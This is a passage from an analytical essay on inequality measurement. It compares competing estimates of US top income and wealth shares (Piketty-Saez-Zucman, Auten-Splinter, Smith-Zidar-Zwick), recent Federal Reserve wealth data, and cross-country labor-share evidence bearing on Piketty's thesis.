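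The richest 1% receive 60–70% of partnership income but only about 15% of sole proprietors' income. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Tax avoidance among large, complex partnerships in the United States* (2025) also reports that partnership income in 2011 went overwhelmingly to high-income people.

Piketty and colleagues first use the excess to cancel the partnership losses that people report, which absorbed 45% of it in 2019. They divide the rest in proportion to reported partnership profits. In the pipeline example, 300 of the 390 raises the partners' income to zero, and the remaining 90 goes to people who reported profits, many of them in law or finance. The method therefore assigns too little income to the pipeline's owners, but most of the missing income goes to other rich people.

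Auten and Splinter combine the excess of partnerships and sole proprietors and divide most of it according to the depreciation on individual returns. Partnerships claim most of their depreciation before passing income on to their owners, so they account for only 5% of the depreciation Auten and Splinter can observe. As a result, 78% of the excess is allocated according to the deductions of sole proprietors, who include ride-share drivers and small shopkeepers. The top 1% gets 11% of it instead of 65%, which lowers the top share by 1.2 points (54% of 2.2). In *Income Inequality in the United States*, an earlier version of the comment, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024) called this an error.

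Auten and Splinter defended their method later that year. Clarke and Kopczuk (2025) report in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality* that Auten and Splinter linked the tax returns of partnerships and S-corporations to those of the owners, estimated the top 1%'s share of all depreciation, and adjusted the result to approximate excess depreciation. Their new estimate was close to the original. Clarke and Kopczuk also doubt that the people with the most partnership income, who are mostly in finance, own the partnerships with the most excess depreciation, such as utilities and real estate companies.

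In their 2026 comment, Piketty and colleagues do not cite the linked data, but they test a similar doubt. Partners in service businesses such as law firms report few losses, while owners of businesses with many physical assets report most of them. Piketty and colleagues therefore tried treating every dollar of reported loss as a dollar of hidden profit, which shifts nearly all the untaxed income toward people who report losses. They also tried assigning 30% of the untaxed income to owners of financial wealth in general, including pension savers, because about that share of partnership income doesn't go directly to individuals. In all the tests, the top 1% still received between 55% and 72% of the untaxed income.

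Assigning partnership income by sole proprietors' deductions is hard to justify, so Piketty and colleagues have the better argument about the original method. The linked data are a more serious reply because they concern actual owners, but total depreciation may be distributed differently from excess depreciation. Auten and Splinter do not appear to have published an answer to the 2026 version. Clarke and Kopczuk observe that searching the published articles for "partnership" or "depreciation" would have turned up no warning about this issue, although it accounts for about 30% of the difference in pretax trends.

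S-corporations raise a similar problem. Auten and Splinter assign the exempt income of S-corporations to owners of C-corporations, who include pension savers, even though individuals own all S-corporations. Piketty and colleagues assign it to S-corporation owners, which is clearly more appropriate. But the Bureau of Economic Analysis has since lowered its estimate of this income from 1.7% to 1.0% of national income, which reduces the effect on the trend from 0.5 points to 0.3.

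### What audits miss

In their breakdown for 2014, Auten and Splinter found that underreported income was the largest source of disagreement, accounting for 2.0 percentage points of the top share. That category combined illegal evasion with legally exempt business income. Piketty and colleagues separate the two and find that evasion explains only 0.2 percentage points of the difference in trends since 1979.

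Auten and Splinter use random audits to estimate how tax evasion is distributed, and these audits find much of the hidden business income on returns that report losses. In Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman* (2020), Splinter argues that this approach fits special audit studies. But auditors detect only about a third of the underreporting that the Internal Revenue Service thinks exists. If a partnership reports a $100 profit and a partner's share is $70, auditors usually check whether the partner reported the $70, but not whether the partnership really earned $100.

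Iselin and Reck (2024) argue in *Comment on “Income Inequality in the United States”* that Auten and Splinter wrongly assume undetected evasion has the same distribution as detected evasion, which lowers the growth of the top share since the 1960s by 0.46 points. Iselin and Reck instead assume that the top 1% hides each type of income in proportion to what it reports, which raises the growth by 0.52 points. Piketty and colleagues' method raises it by another 0.6 points because it moves more people into the top group, and Iselin and Reck think this may overstate the increase.

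The abstract of a later version, quoted in The Unassuming Economist's *Misreported Income and the Dynamics of Income Inequality*, gives a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.8 points for how much including misreported income raises the growth of the top pretax share between 1962 and 2019. The method of Piketty and colleagues gives an increase of 0.6 points, and Auten and Splinter's gives a decrease of 0.3.

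*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) also finds that recent random audits miss sophisticated evasion through offshore accounts and pass-through businesses. Reck and Zucman co-wrote it, so this is not fully independent support. Still, the evidence on evasion is against Auten and Splinter, although the amounts are small.

### Pensions, shares and public spending

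Auten and Splinter divide pension funds' investment income among everyone with pension rights, including people whose pensions have no assets behind them. Government workers hold 93% of these unfunded rights. Piketty and colleagues object that this method credits Illinois schoolteachers with part of Amazon's profit even if their pension system owns no shares. The objection is correct, but the 10.3% share that Piketty and colleagues use for the top 1% may be too high. According to Federal Reserve data that they cite, the top 1% owned 8.3% of funded pension wealth in 2019, halfway between their figure and Auten and Splinter's 6.3%. Those data omit individual retirement accounts, which are slightly more concentrated.

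Auten and Splinter assign three quarters of the retained profit on directly owned shares in proportion to dividends. This works badly for companies that retain all their profit. Jeff Bezos, Warren Buffett and three other billionaires had claims on about $16 billion of profit in 2019 from companies that paid no dividends. Piketty and colleagues rely more on capital gains and published lists of large fortunes. They accept that people can reasonably disagree about how to assign this profit. Auten and Splinter's tests show that giving dividends and capital gains equal weight barely changes the top income share.

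How to treat consumption taxes is mostly a matter of definition. National income includes sales taxes, but no worker or owner receives them as income. Auten and Splinter add them to the pretax income of the shoppers who pay them, so someone who lives entirely on benefits and pays $500 in sales tax has a pretax income of $500. Piketty and colleagues scale up everyone's income by the same percentage, so the taxes don't affect the pretax distribution.

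Government consumption covers services such as schools, police and defense. Auten and Splinter divide half of it equally, which adds about $4,500 to each person's income in 2019, and the other half in proportion to posttax income. Piketty and colleagues divide all of it in proportion to posttax income, which leaves inequality unchanged. Taken literally, this means the richest 1% receive 15% of the benefit of national defense. An equal division also slows the measured rise in inequality, even if spending stays constant as a share of income. If spending worth 8% of national income is divided equally, the top 1% gets 0.08 percentage points of national income, whatever its income share. Under a proportional division, the amount rises from 0.7 points when its share is 8.5% to 1.2 points when its share is 15%.

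Auten and Splinter treat the deficit as future taxes and divide it according to current federal taxes, because large deficits have often preceded tax increases. Piketty and colleagues again divide it in proportion to income, since nobody yet knows who will pay. Neither choice is a mistake, and better data could not settle how to treat the deficit, consumption taxes or government consumption, which together account for about 1.5 points of the 5.2-point gap between the posttax trends.

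### Choices that no measure avoids

Clarke and Kopczuk argue that every measure of income inequality requires debatable choices. In principle, a person's income is everything they consume plus any increase in their wealth. National income includes retained profit but falls short of that ideal because it leaves out other increases in share and house prices. It also leaves out unpaid housework, which would have added more than 25% to American GDP in 2020.

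Tax returns identify who receives income but cover a shrinking share of it. National accounts cover more income but don't record who receives it, so researchers have to decide how to assign the income missing from tax returns. If they assign all of it in proportion to reported income, they reproduce the distribution on tax returns. Any other rule needs additional evidence, which rarely measures the distribution of the missing income directly.

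Published estimates of the top 1%'s income share in recent years range from under 9% to almost 25%. In The Economist's *Why economists are at war over inequality*, Kopczuk describes the competing papers as giving "(wide) bounds for where the truth might be". Two estimates of the same thing can sensibly be read this way, but the full range exaggerates the uncertainty because some estimates include capital gains and others subtract taxes.

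Splinter writes in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023) that alternative assumptions change the top share little. In the published tests, the posttax share for 2019 stays between 7.5% and 9.3% under several combinations of assumptions. But those tests don't vary the assumption about who receives partnerships' excess depreciation, which affects the pretax trend more than any other item. Matching every business to its owners, as researchers in Norway and several other countries have begun to do, would show more directly who receives it.

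### How large a rise the evidence allows

The pretax income share of the top 1% has risen since 1979 in both series, by 4.4 points in Auten and Splinter's and 8.2 in the other. Accepting only the corrections for partnerships, S-corporations (at the revised size) and unfunded pensions would raise Auten and Splinter's estimate to about 6 points, or about 5 if their linked data on partnerships hold up. The same corrections would raise their estimate of the posttax increase from 1.4 points to about 3. The pretax rise is therefore well established, but the posttax rise could be fairly small.

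The posttax figures matter most for claim 6, that concentration does not correct itself. Taxes and government spending offset about two thirds of the pretax rise in top income shares in Auten and Splinter's series, but only about a fifth in the series by Piketty and colleagues. Auten and Splinter's result would support Acemoglu and Robinson's view that politics can correct what markets produce, although it depends partly on counting public services as the same amount of income for everyone.

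Neither series tests claim 2 directly, because that claim is about who owns wealth, and much top income comes from work, as Piketty acknowledges. For example, a surgeon who owns a busy practice can raise the top income share without owning much capital. Iselin and Reck put pass-through income at about a third of all income in the top 1%. If as much as three quarters of that profit comes from the owners' own work, as Smith and co-authors estimated, up to a quarter of the group's income is pay for work received as profit.

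Partnerships' excess depreciation comes largely from equipment, pipelines, rental housing and other assets, so it is more clearly income from capital than a surgeon's profit is. Who receives it therefore matters more to the capital-concentration thesis than its 1.1-point effect on the trend suggests.

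## The dispute over top wealth shares in the United States

Most Americans never have to report what they own, so economists must infer how concentrated wealth is. They disagree less about wealth concentration than about income concentration. Every major series shows that the richest 1%'s share of wealth has grown since the 1980s, as claim 2 predicts. The main dispute is about the richest 0.01%, or one person in ten thousand.

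### Estimating wealth that nobody reports

Ordinary surveys miss most of the very rich. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2021), in *Twenty years and Counting*, note that a random survey of 10,000 households would include ten from the top 0.1% and one from the top 0.01%. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, conducted every three years, uses tax data to find additional rich families. But it leaves out the people on the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans to protect their privacy.

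Estate tax returns list what rich people owned when they died. If one in 50 people of a certain age dies each year, researchers count each estate as 50 living people. Few rich people die in any one year, so the estimates are erratic. The rich also live longer than average. If only one in 100 rich people of that age dies each year, each estate should count as 100 people, which doubles the estimate of their wealth.

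Journalists compile rich lists mainly from public records of large shareholdings. This method works well for someone like Jeff Bezos, who owns a large block of Amazon shares, but it can miss an old fortune spread over many investments. Piketty, Saez and Zucman use such lists to calculate, without any assumptions about tax data, that the share of household wealth held by the richest 0.00001% of Americans (18 people in 2021) rose from 0.13% in 1982 to about 1.35%.

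Capitalization works backward from the income on tax returns:

wealth = income from an asset / rate of return on that asset.

A woman who reports $35,000 of interest owns $3.5 million in bonds and deposits if they yield 1%, but only $1 million if they yield 3.5%.

Using the wrong rate causes a larger error when interest rates are low. Suppose the rich always earn 2.5 percentage points more than the average saver. When the average is 6%, a rich saver with $35,000 of interest earns 8.5% and owns about $412,000. A researcher who applies the average rate will estimate $583,000, which is 42% too high. When the average is 1%, a rich saver with the same interest owns $1 million, but the researcher will estimate $3.5 million. Assuming equal returns can therefore make wealth seem to be growing more concentrated just because interest rates have fallen.

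### Do the rich earn higher interest?

In 2016 Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman inferred wealth from income in a century of American tax data, assuming that everyone earns the same return on a given type of asset. They estimated that the top 0.1% owned 7% of wealth in 1978 and 22% in 2012. They found that the rich earned slightly more interest after the 2008 financial crisis, but allowed for this only in an appendix.

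In *Top Wealth in America* (2023), Smith, Zidar and Zwick studied the difference in returns much more closely. They linked 3.2 billion records of interest payments between 2001 and 2016 to the people who received them. Most savers receive their interest mainly from banks, but people at the very top receive it mainly through partnerships, some of which are funds that buy distressed debt or make risky loans. Smith and his co-authors estimated what these funds earn by taking partnerships that distribute almost nothing but interest and dividing that interest by the partnerships' assets. The return was about 6% in 2016, compared with roughly 0.4% to 1.2% on bank accounts.

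Overall, they estimate that the top 0.01% earned 3.8% on fixed-income assets, about 3.5 times the average. They also estimated how risky each group's assets are from how its interest income moves with market rates, and found a similar ratio, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 4.3.

Saez and Zucman accepted that the difference was lasting and added it to their main series in *Trends in US Income and Wealth Inequality* (2020), but used a different method and a smaller gap in returns. The table compares the results with the series they published with Piketty in 2018. Each cell gives the figure for 1989, then the figure for 2016.

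| Share of wealth | Equal returns, 2018 series | Saez and Zucman, revised | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 26.6% to 36.6% | 28.6% to 36.3% | 27.1% to 33.7% |
| Top 0.1% | 10.7% to 18.6% | 12.1% to 18.4% | 11.1% to 15.7% |
| Top 0.01% | 4.1% to 9.5% | 5.2% to 9.3% | 4.2% to 7.1% |

The revision hardly changed Saez and Zucman's estimates for 2016, but it raised those for 1989, so the increase in the top 0.1% share shrank from 7.9 percentage points to 6.3. Smith and his co-authors find an increase of 4.6 points. They conclude that accounting for unequal returns does not change the basic finding that wealth inequality is high and has risen substantially.

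Smith, Zidar and Zwick have also revised their estimates. They put the top 0.1% share in 2016 at 14% in a 2020 draft and at 15.0% in a 2021 draft. Their estimate for the top 1% rose by 2.2 percentage points between the 2021 draft and the published article, almost as much as the 2.6-point gap that remains between the two teams' estimates.

### Billionaires with little taxable income

Capitalization fails when a rich person's assets produce no taxable income. In a reply also titled *Top Wealth in America*, Saez and Zucman (2022) point out that Smith's team estimates people's shareholdings by multiplying their dividends by 33 and their realized capital gains by 3.7. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, paid no dividend in 2016, and he realized no gains on his shares. The method therefore values his stake at zero, although it was worth $72 billion.

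The method can also overestimate wealth. It values Bill Gates's Microsoft shares at $15.5 billion instead of $11.4 billion because he realized large gains that year. But underestimates are far more common. The 400 richest Americans' large stakes in listed companies were worth $865 billion, but the method puts their value at only about $400 billion. The difference was 0.6% of all American wealth.

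Saez and Zucman are right about this, because public filings record the stakes directly. Smith and his co-authors acknowledge the problem and offer an alternative series that matches the *Forbes* totals. That series closes nearly half the gap between the two teams' estimates for the top 0.01%.

The argument about interest is less conclusive. The funds in Smith's sample distributed only 3% of the interest that partnerships paid out in 2016. Saez and Zucman estimate that American hedge funds, which held about ten times as much in interest-bearing assets, earned 2% rather than 6%. But they calculated this by applying market yields to the funds' holdings, without observing what rich households received. Hedge funds are also only one kind of partnership.

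They also argue that Smith's team undervalues businesses that people own through a chain of partnerships. If a family owns a holding partnership that owns an oil company, the holding partnership's tax return doesn't show the oil company's sales, so a valuation based on that return is too low.

Both teams estimate that the top 0.01% held about 2.5% of wealth in the 1970s. One finds that this share had nearly tripled by 2016, and the other finds that it had nearly quadrupled. The billionaires' missing shares support the higher estimate.

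### How share prices move the latest figures

The most recent estimates come from the Federal Reserve. Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026) reports that the top 1% owned 32.5% in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share since the series began in 1989. The next 9% of households owned 36.4%, the next 40% owned 28.8% and the bottom half owned 2.3%. In 1990 the top 1% owned 22.5%, according to Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*. These levels aren't directly comparable with Smith's, partly because the Federal Reserve counts households, while Smith counts individuals and splits couples' wealth equally.

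Share prices have a large effect on these figures because the top 1% own about half of all shares and mutual funds but a much smaller part of other wealth. Suppose households own shares worth 100 and other assets worth 300, and the top 1% own 50 of the shares and 70 of the rest. They hold 120/400, or 30%, of all wealth. If share prices rise by 20%, their portion rises to 130/420, or 31%, although nobody has saved or bought anything. If the other assets rise by 20% instead, it falls to 29%.

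House prices matter most to the bottom half, whose wealth is mostly in mortgaged homes. A family with a $200,000 house and a $180,000 mortgage loses all its home equity if prices fall by 10%. After the housing crash, the bottom half's share of wealth fell below 1%.

Megaw (2026) reports in *Oregon's Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* that household wealth grew by a record $12.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, of which stocks accounted for $10.7 trillion. The next table follows the top 0.1%. Its data come from the St. Louis Fed's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026) and *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from Osmonbekov's *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (2026).

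| Quarter | Shares and funds, $ trillion | Net worth, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 13.3 | 24.8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 13.7 | 25.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 13.3 | 25.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 16.2 | almost 28 |

Stocks account for nearly all the changes in the group's wealth, including the small drop in early 2026. But this result is partly built into the Federal Reserve's method. The *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that staff take each group's share of each type of asset from the Survey of Consumer Finances, project those shares forward from the latest survey, and apply them to national totals. When the stock market rises, the method automatically assigns much of the gain to the rich.

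A new survey can therefore change the estimates. The Federal Reserve published its second-quarter estimates in September 2026 and the results of its 2025 survey in October. Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026) quotes the survey report's conclusion that wealth inequality had changed little since 2022. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026), by contrast, describes a recent surge in the quarterly estimates, driven by three years of stock market gains. Both findings could be right, since the survey leaves out the *Forbes* 400 and took place before the 2026 boom. But if the survey shows that the rich own less of the stock market than the Federal Reserve had projected, part of the recent rise may disappear.

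Economists disagree about what caused the rise. Eric Zwick, Smith's co-author, told Osmonbekov that the widening gap within the top 1% seemed to result from specific recent shocks rather than a deep structural change. Saez attributes the rising top share to the stock market boom. Piketty told Stateline that "there's nothing natural about this" and blamed policy, adding that politics can change course quickly. On any of these views, the recent figures support claim 2 but give little support to claim 4, that accumulation itself is the cause.

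### Should Social Security count as wealth?

None of these estimates includes future benefits from Social Security, the American state pension. Leaving them out can be misleading because people who expect a state pension have less need to save. Smith and his co-authors note that counting state pensions and other unfunded pension rights would flatten the upward trend in wealth concentration.

Suppose the top 1% own 30 out of 100 in private wealth, and everyone has an equal claim to Social Security benefits worth 20 in total. Including the benefits lowers the top share from 30% to about 25%. If the top 1% later own 35 out of 100 and the benefits are worth 50, their share of private wealth has risen by five points, but their share including benefits has fallen to about 24%.

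The value of the benefits depends heavily on the interest rate. A pension of $20,000 a year for 20 years, starting 20 years from now, is worth about $94,000 today at an interest rate of 5% and $296,000 at 1%. A worker's estimated wealth can therefore triple with no change in the promised pension. The higher estimate may still be right, since low interest rates also raise the prices of shares and houses, and buying the same pension privately would cost more too. But part of the flattening may come from falling interest rates rather than more generous benefits.

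A more basic objection to counting future Social Security benefits as wealth is that people can't sell them, borrow against them or leave them to their children, and Congress can reduce them. Workers will also keep paying Social Security tax until they retire, so a full calculation should subtract those payments.

Counting Social Security as wealth makes sense for measuring how well people can provide for old age. It makes less sense for testing claim 2, which is about who owns property. A retired cleaner's Social Security pension may be worth as much as someone else's shares, but it gives her no vote in a company and she can't leave it to her heirs.

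### Founders, active owners and heirs

In Piketty's version of the thesis, inherited wealth comes to dominate when r stays well above g. The largest American fortunes don't yet fit this prediction. The six largest individual stakes in listed companies in 2016, as listed by Saez and Zucman, belonged to Buffett, Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who all founded or built up the companies. Amazon, Facebook and Google did not exist in 1990. Piketty and his co-authors acknowledge that fortunes like Bezos's grew mainly because investors expected future profits, not because income was reinvested.

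But ranking individuals understates the importance of inheritance. Three children of Walmart's founder, Sam Walton, come next on the list. The Walton family members and family trust on the list together held Walmart shares worth about $97 billion, more than Buffett's stake. The list also covers only stakes above 5% of a listed company, and heirs often fall below that threshold after a family divides its property. About 100 relatives own Cargill, a large private food company, but only ten of them were on the *Forbes* list.

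Below the billionaires, many rich people run their own businesses. *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich* (Ensign and Lahart, 2026) describes a typical member of the top 0.1% as someone who owns several car dealerships or an heir who lives off investments. Smith and his co-authors find that the top 1% own two thirds of the wealth in pass-through businesses, but that share doesn't show how many owners inherited the business or the money to start it.

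Many fortunes are also partly inherited. Suppose a man inherits a company worth $10 million and expands it until it is worth $100 million 40 years later. If only the original $10 million counts as inherited, that is 10% of his fortune. But if he had invested the $10 million at 5% and reinvested the income, he would have had about $70 million, so one could also call 70% of his fortune inherited.

Like the billionaire rankings, the Federal Reserve's series doesn't follow families, so it can't settle the question. The prominence of founders is good evidence that heirs do not yet dominate the very largest fortunes, but weaker evidence about the coming decades, because most of the great technology fortunes have not yet passed to a second generation.

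## What differences between countries show

Testing claim 5, that the tendency is universal across market economies, requires evidence from more than one country. German and Japanese companies can buy much the same robots and software as American ones, and they compete in many of the same markets. If accumulation or technology raises capital's share by itself, the share should rise in all three countries. A defender of the claim can allow exceptions where strong unions or high taxes push the other way, but has to name the opposing force and measure it separately from the outcome. Inferring strong institutions from low inequality would explain any exception without testing the claim.

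### Treating housing and the self-employed alike

Karabarbounis and Neiman used data on corporations to find that labor's share had fallen in most countries. In *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share*, Gutiérrez and Piton (2020) argue that those data aren't comparable because countries define corporations differently. The United States counts only legally organized corporations. Most other countries follow United Nations guidelines and also count cooperatives, some partnerships and other bodies that act independently of their owners.

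In France, organizations that run rent-controlled housing count as corporations, and they own about 15% of the country's homes. Dwellings make up 30% of the French corporate sector's fixed assets, compared with 16% in the European Union as a whole and 1% in the United States. Housing employs hardly anyone, so labor receives about 6% of the income from housing, compared with 66% in the rest of the corporate sector. If housing grows from 5% to 10% of corporate output, labor's overall share falls from 63% to 60%, even if no business changes how it divides its income.

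Foreign corporate sectors also include many self-employed people, who work as much as 15% of the sector's hours in Italy. Unless statisticians estimate what that work is worth, all the income from it counts as profit.

Gutiérrez and Piton's main method avoids both problems by using data on industries:

labor share = (pay of employees + estimated pay of the self-employed) / output,

where every term leaves out real estate, farming and mostly public services such as health and education. Like the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they assume that the self-employed earn as much per hour as employees. Because this method also removes offices and shops, they check it with another that keeps to corporations, subtracts their housing and adds pay for the self-employed. The results are similar for the years since 1995, when the second series begins.

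Between 1970 and 2015, labor's share fell by 7.4 percentage points in the United States and 12.1 in Canada. It fell by only 1.8 points in France and rose in Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain. The average for 33 advanced economies other than the United States rose by 0.4 points.

The choice of years matters almost as much as housing. In the data that Autor and Salomons used, Germany's labor share fell by 4.8 points between 1970 and 2007. Removing real estate adds 4.6 points, and extending the series to 2015 adds another 3.2, because 2007 was a historic low. Using newer data adds 1.3 points, and leaving out health and education subtracts 1.8. Together, these four changes turn the fall into a rise of 2.5 points.

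The measured decline also depends on the starting year. In Europe and Japan, labor's share jumped in the 1970s, when oil became expensive and wages were slow to adjust to weaker productivity growth, then fell back in the 1980s. Studies that begin in 1975 or 1980 therefore start when the share was unusually high. Starting in 1970 is more reasonable because the share had been stable for the previous two decades.

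Bergholt and colleagues, who include housing, find that the labor share fell by about 10% in the largest euro-area economies between 1980 and 2000. But they agree with Gutiérrez and Piton that Europe's share was fairly stable after 2000, when the American share was falling fastest. On either measure, this difference in timing is hard to reconcile with a universal tendency for the labor share to fall.

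Removing housing is the right way to study how businesses divide their income, but claim 1 is about all income, and housing is capital. Gutiérrez and Piton's result, like Rognlie's housing figures, therefore weakens Marx's version of the claim most.

### Has labor's share fallen worldwide?

Estimates for the whole world do show a fall. *World Inequality Report 2026* (Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues, 2025) puts labor's share of world income at 61% in 1980 and 53% in 2025. The figures come from *Extending WID National Accounts Series* (2025), in which Dietrich, Nievas and colleagues cover 216 countries and call their series "very uncertain in many ways". The series includes housing and doesn't subtract depreciation. Many countries don't publish the necessary accounts, so Dietrich and colleagues fill the gaps with estimates, often from countries with similar incomes.

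The world labor share can also fall without any employer paying its workers a smaller share. Dietrich and colleagues count 60% of self-employment income as pay for work, so the measured share falls if a street vendor takes a job at a company whose labor share is 50%. They say their assumption reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Growth in poorer countries, which tend to have lower labor shares, may have a similar effect. If labor receives 60% of income in a rich country and 50% in a poor one, and the poor country grows from 20% to 50% of their combined income, the combined labor share falls from 58% to 55%, even though neither country's share has changed.

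Figures from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, suggest a smaller fall in recent decades. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024) reports that over about two decades labor income grew by 53% and productivity by 58%. Since 1.53 divided by 1.58 is about 0.97, a labor share of 54% would have fallen to about 52%, a drop of about two percentage points, not five. According to Human Resources Online's *Global labour income share continues to decline*, nearly 40% of the decline came in the pandemic years 2020–2022, and the share then stagnated. Because so much of the fall came in a few exceptional years, it is weak evidence of a steady tendency.

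### Labor shares and wealth side by side

The table combines Gutiérrez and Piton's labor shares with the latest top income shares from Gómez-Carrera and colleagues, who measure income before income tax but after pensions and unemployment benefits.

| Country | Change in labor share, 1970–2015, points | Top 1% share of income | Top 1% share of wealth | Top 10% share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
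| United States | −7.4 | 20.7% | 34.8% | 69.6% |
| Canada | −12.1 | 9.4% | 29.3% | 60.4% |
| France | −1.8 | 11.8% | 27.4% | 59.7% |
| Germany | +2.5 | 13.2% | 27.7% | 58.4% |
| Italy | +3.3 | 9.1% | 22.1% | 56.1% |
| Japan | +4.4 | 12.6% | 24.2% | 58.7% |
| Britain | +5.2 | 12.9% | 21.3% | 57.1% |
| Sweden | no separate figure | 9.4% | 27.2% | 68.2% |
| China | no separate figure | 15.7% | 30.2% | 67.9% |

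The top shares for Japan and China are the least reliable. Gómez-Carrera and colleagues rate the two countries' inequality data at 6 and 7 out of 20 for openness and quality, compared with 15.5 for the United States.

Among the first seven countries, wealth tends to be more concentrated where labor's share fell, or rose least (correlation −0.78). This fits the thesis, but seven countries are very few, and the comparison is between the change in labor's share and the level of wealth concentration. The correlation with top income shares is much weaker, at −0.18. Canada has the largest fall in labor's share but one of the lowest top income shares. In Japan, labor's share rose, yet the top 10% receive 43% of income, nearly as much as in the United States.

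Changes in top wealth shares since the 1980s also vary by country. In the United States, the top 1% share has risen by several percentage points according to every major estimate. In France, the top 10% owned 50–60% of wealth in the 1980s and own about 60% now, so any increase has been modest.

In China, income inequality rose sharply for decades and then leveled off. The average income of the top 10% was 29 times that of the bottom half in 2014 and 31 times in 2024. Over the same decade this ratio rose from 15 to 17 in France, fell from 18 to 17 in Britain and stayed at about 35 in the United States. China is an awkward test of a theory about market economies, since private fortunes grew partly because the government began allowing private ownership.

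Debt accounts for much of why Sweden, despite its very equal incomes, appears to have wealth as concentrated as in the United States. The bottom half of Swedes together owe more than they own, and their net wealth is −11% of the total. The top half's wealth therefore adds up to 111% of the total, which inflates the top shares. The top 10% own 61% of the top half's wealth in Sweden, compared with 63% in France and 70% in the United States. Waldenström's estimate for the Swedish top 1%, 18–22% of wealth, is also well below the 27% in the table. This difference is about as large as the gap between Sweden and the United States in the table.

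### Which explanations fit?

Piketty's formula for the wealth-income ratio, the saving rate divided by the growth rate, implies that slow-growing countries should have the most wealth relative to income if saving rates are similar. The largest recent changes in Asia did not fit this prediction. According to Gómez-Carrera and colleagues, China's national wealth climbed to about nine years of income by the early 2020s, the highest ratio of any major economy, after decades of rapid growth. Japan's ratio stalled when its property boom collapsed in the 1990s, even though its growth had slowed. An economy growing by 6% a year would have to save 54% of its net income to reach a ratio of nine through saving alone. Rising asset prices must therefore explain much of China's increase.

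Gutiérrez and Piton think their results cast doubt on most technological explanations. Equipment became cheaper and automation spread in all these countries, yet labor's share of manufacturing fell sharply in the United States and stayed fairly stable in Europe. They suggest that competition may have weakened in America but not in Europe. This fits the timing, but the evidence for a large rise in American markups has since become weaker, and Autor and colleagues found similar trends toward large firms on both continents.

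Bergholt and colleagues reach a different conclusion. Their estimates for 2001–2022 imply a gap of 5.6 points between the American and European changes in labor's share. Labor-saving technology adds 8.3 points to this gap and markups add 1.9, while other forces narrow it. But their broad category of labor-saving technology doesn't explain why inventions available on both continents would reduce labor's share on only one.

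Workers' bargaining power explains changes in labor's share better in Europe. Bergholt and colleagues find that workers' growing power raised labor's share there between 1960 and 1980, and that weaker bargaining power and a larger supply of workers then lowered it. Britain is a problem for a theory based on unions alone. Its unions lost about half their members after 1979, but Gutiérrez and Piton find that labor's share was higher in 2015 than in 1970.

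The best-supported explanation for why wealth concentration has changed differently across countries is the price of houses relative to shares. Gómez-Carrera and colleagues cite work by Thomas Blanchet and Clara Martínez-Toledano, who found that house prices rose faster relative to share prices in Western Europe than in the United States. Because the richest own much more of the stock market than of the housing stock, wealth concentration can rise in one country and fall in another even if the two are equally capitalist and do not differ in saving.

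State pensions reduce the need to save, which helps explain why the poorer half of Swedes have so little wealth even though incomes in Sweden are so equal.

The effect of taxes is harder to assess. Gómez-Carrera and colleagues find that taxes reduce the gap between top and bottom incomes more in North America and Oceania than in any other region, so progressive taxation cannot by itself explain why Europe is more equal. European countries redistribute more through benefits, and their incomes are already more equal before income tax. High taxes could still have contributed to this pre-tax equality, for example by slowing the growth of fortunes or giving people less reason to bargain for very high salaries.

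### Piketty's restatement

These differences fit Piketty's 2025 position better than the one most readers took from his 2014 book. He now regards *A Brief History of Equality* (2022) as the clearest statement of his views. Its main message is that the world has moved toward equality since the late eighteenth century. He writes that the 2020s are more equal than 1950 or 1900, which were in many respects more equal than 1850 or 1780. In his account, revolts, wars and social movements drove the change, and institutions such as universal suffrage, free education, public health insurance and progressive taxes made it last.

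Piketty still lists r > g, along with the capture of governments by elites, as a powerful force for inequality that only "equally powerful countervailing institutions" can defeat. But he also says that inequality is not economic or technological and that politics and institutions determine most of it. He says that further movement toward equality in this century will depend entirely on whether social movements can win power and propose workable institutions.

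The long movement toward equality is easiest to defend for legal status and political rights, since in 1780 slavery was legal in much of the world and hardly anyone could vote. The evidence is weaker for income. Piketty says incomes have become more equal within most regions, but figures from Andreescu and colleagues, who use the same database, show little change over the past century outside the rich countries. The evidence is much stronger for property in Europe.

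His explanation for the loss of momentum since 1980 is also political. Left-wing parties in nearly every Western democracy have become parties of the highly educated, and poorer voters have split between big cities and smaller towns, which makes redistribution harder to organize. Even if this is true, a change common to nearly every Western democracy cannot alone explain why top shares rose so much more in the United States than in France.

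### What politics does to the forecast

Adding politics makes the theory more accurate. High top shares in the United States, lower ones in France and a rising labor share in Britain are compatible with a tendency toward concentration that institutions can outweigh, but not with an unconditional version of claim 5.

The theory now rules out very little, because weak institutions can explain any rise in wealth concentration and strong ones any fall. Piketty doesn't say how high an inheritance tax must be, or how many workers must belong to unions, before the equalizing forces outweigh the forces that concentrate wealth. Without such thresholds, nobody can derive a forecast for a particular country. The theory also no longer supports claim 6 in its original form, because voters can reverse concentration if they organize well enough.

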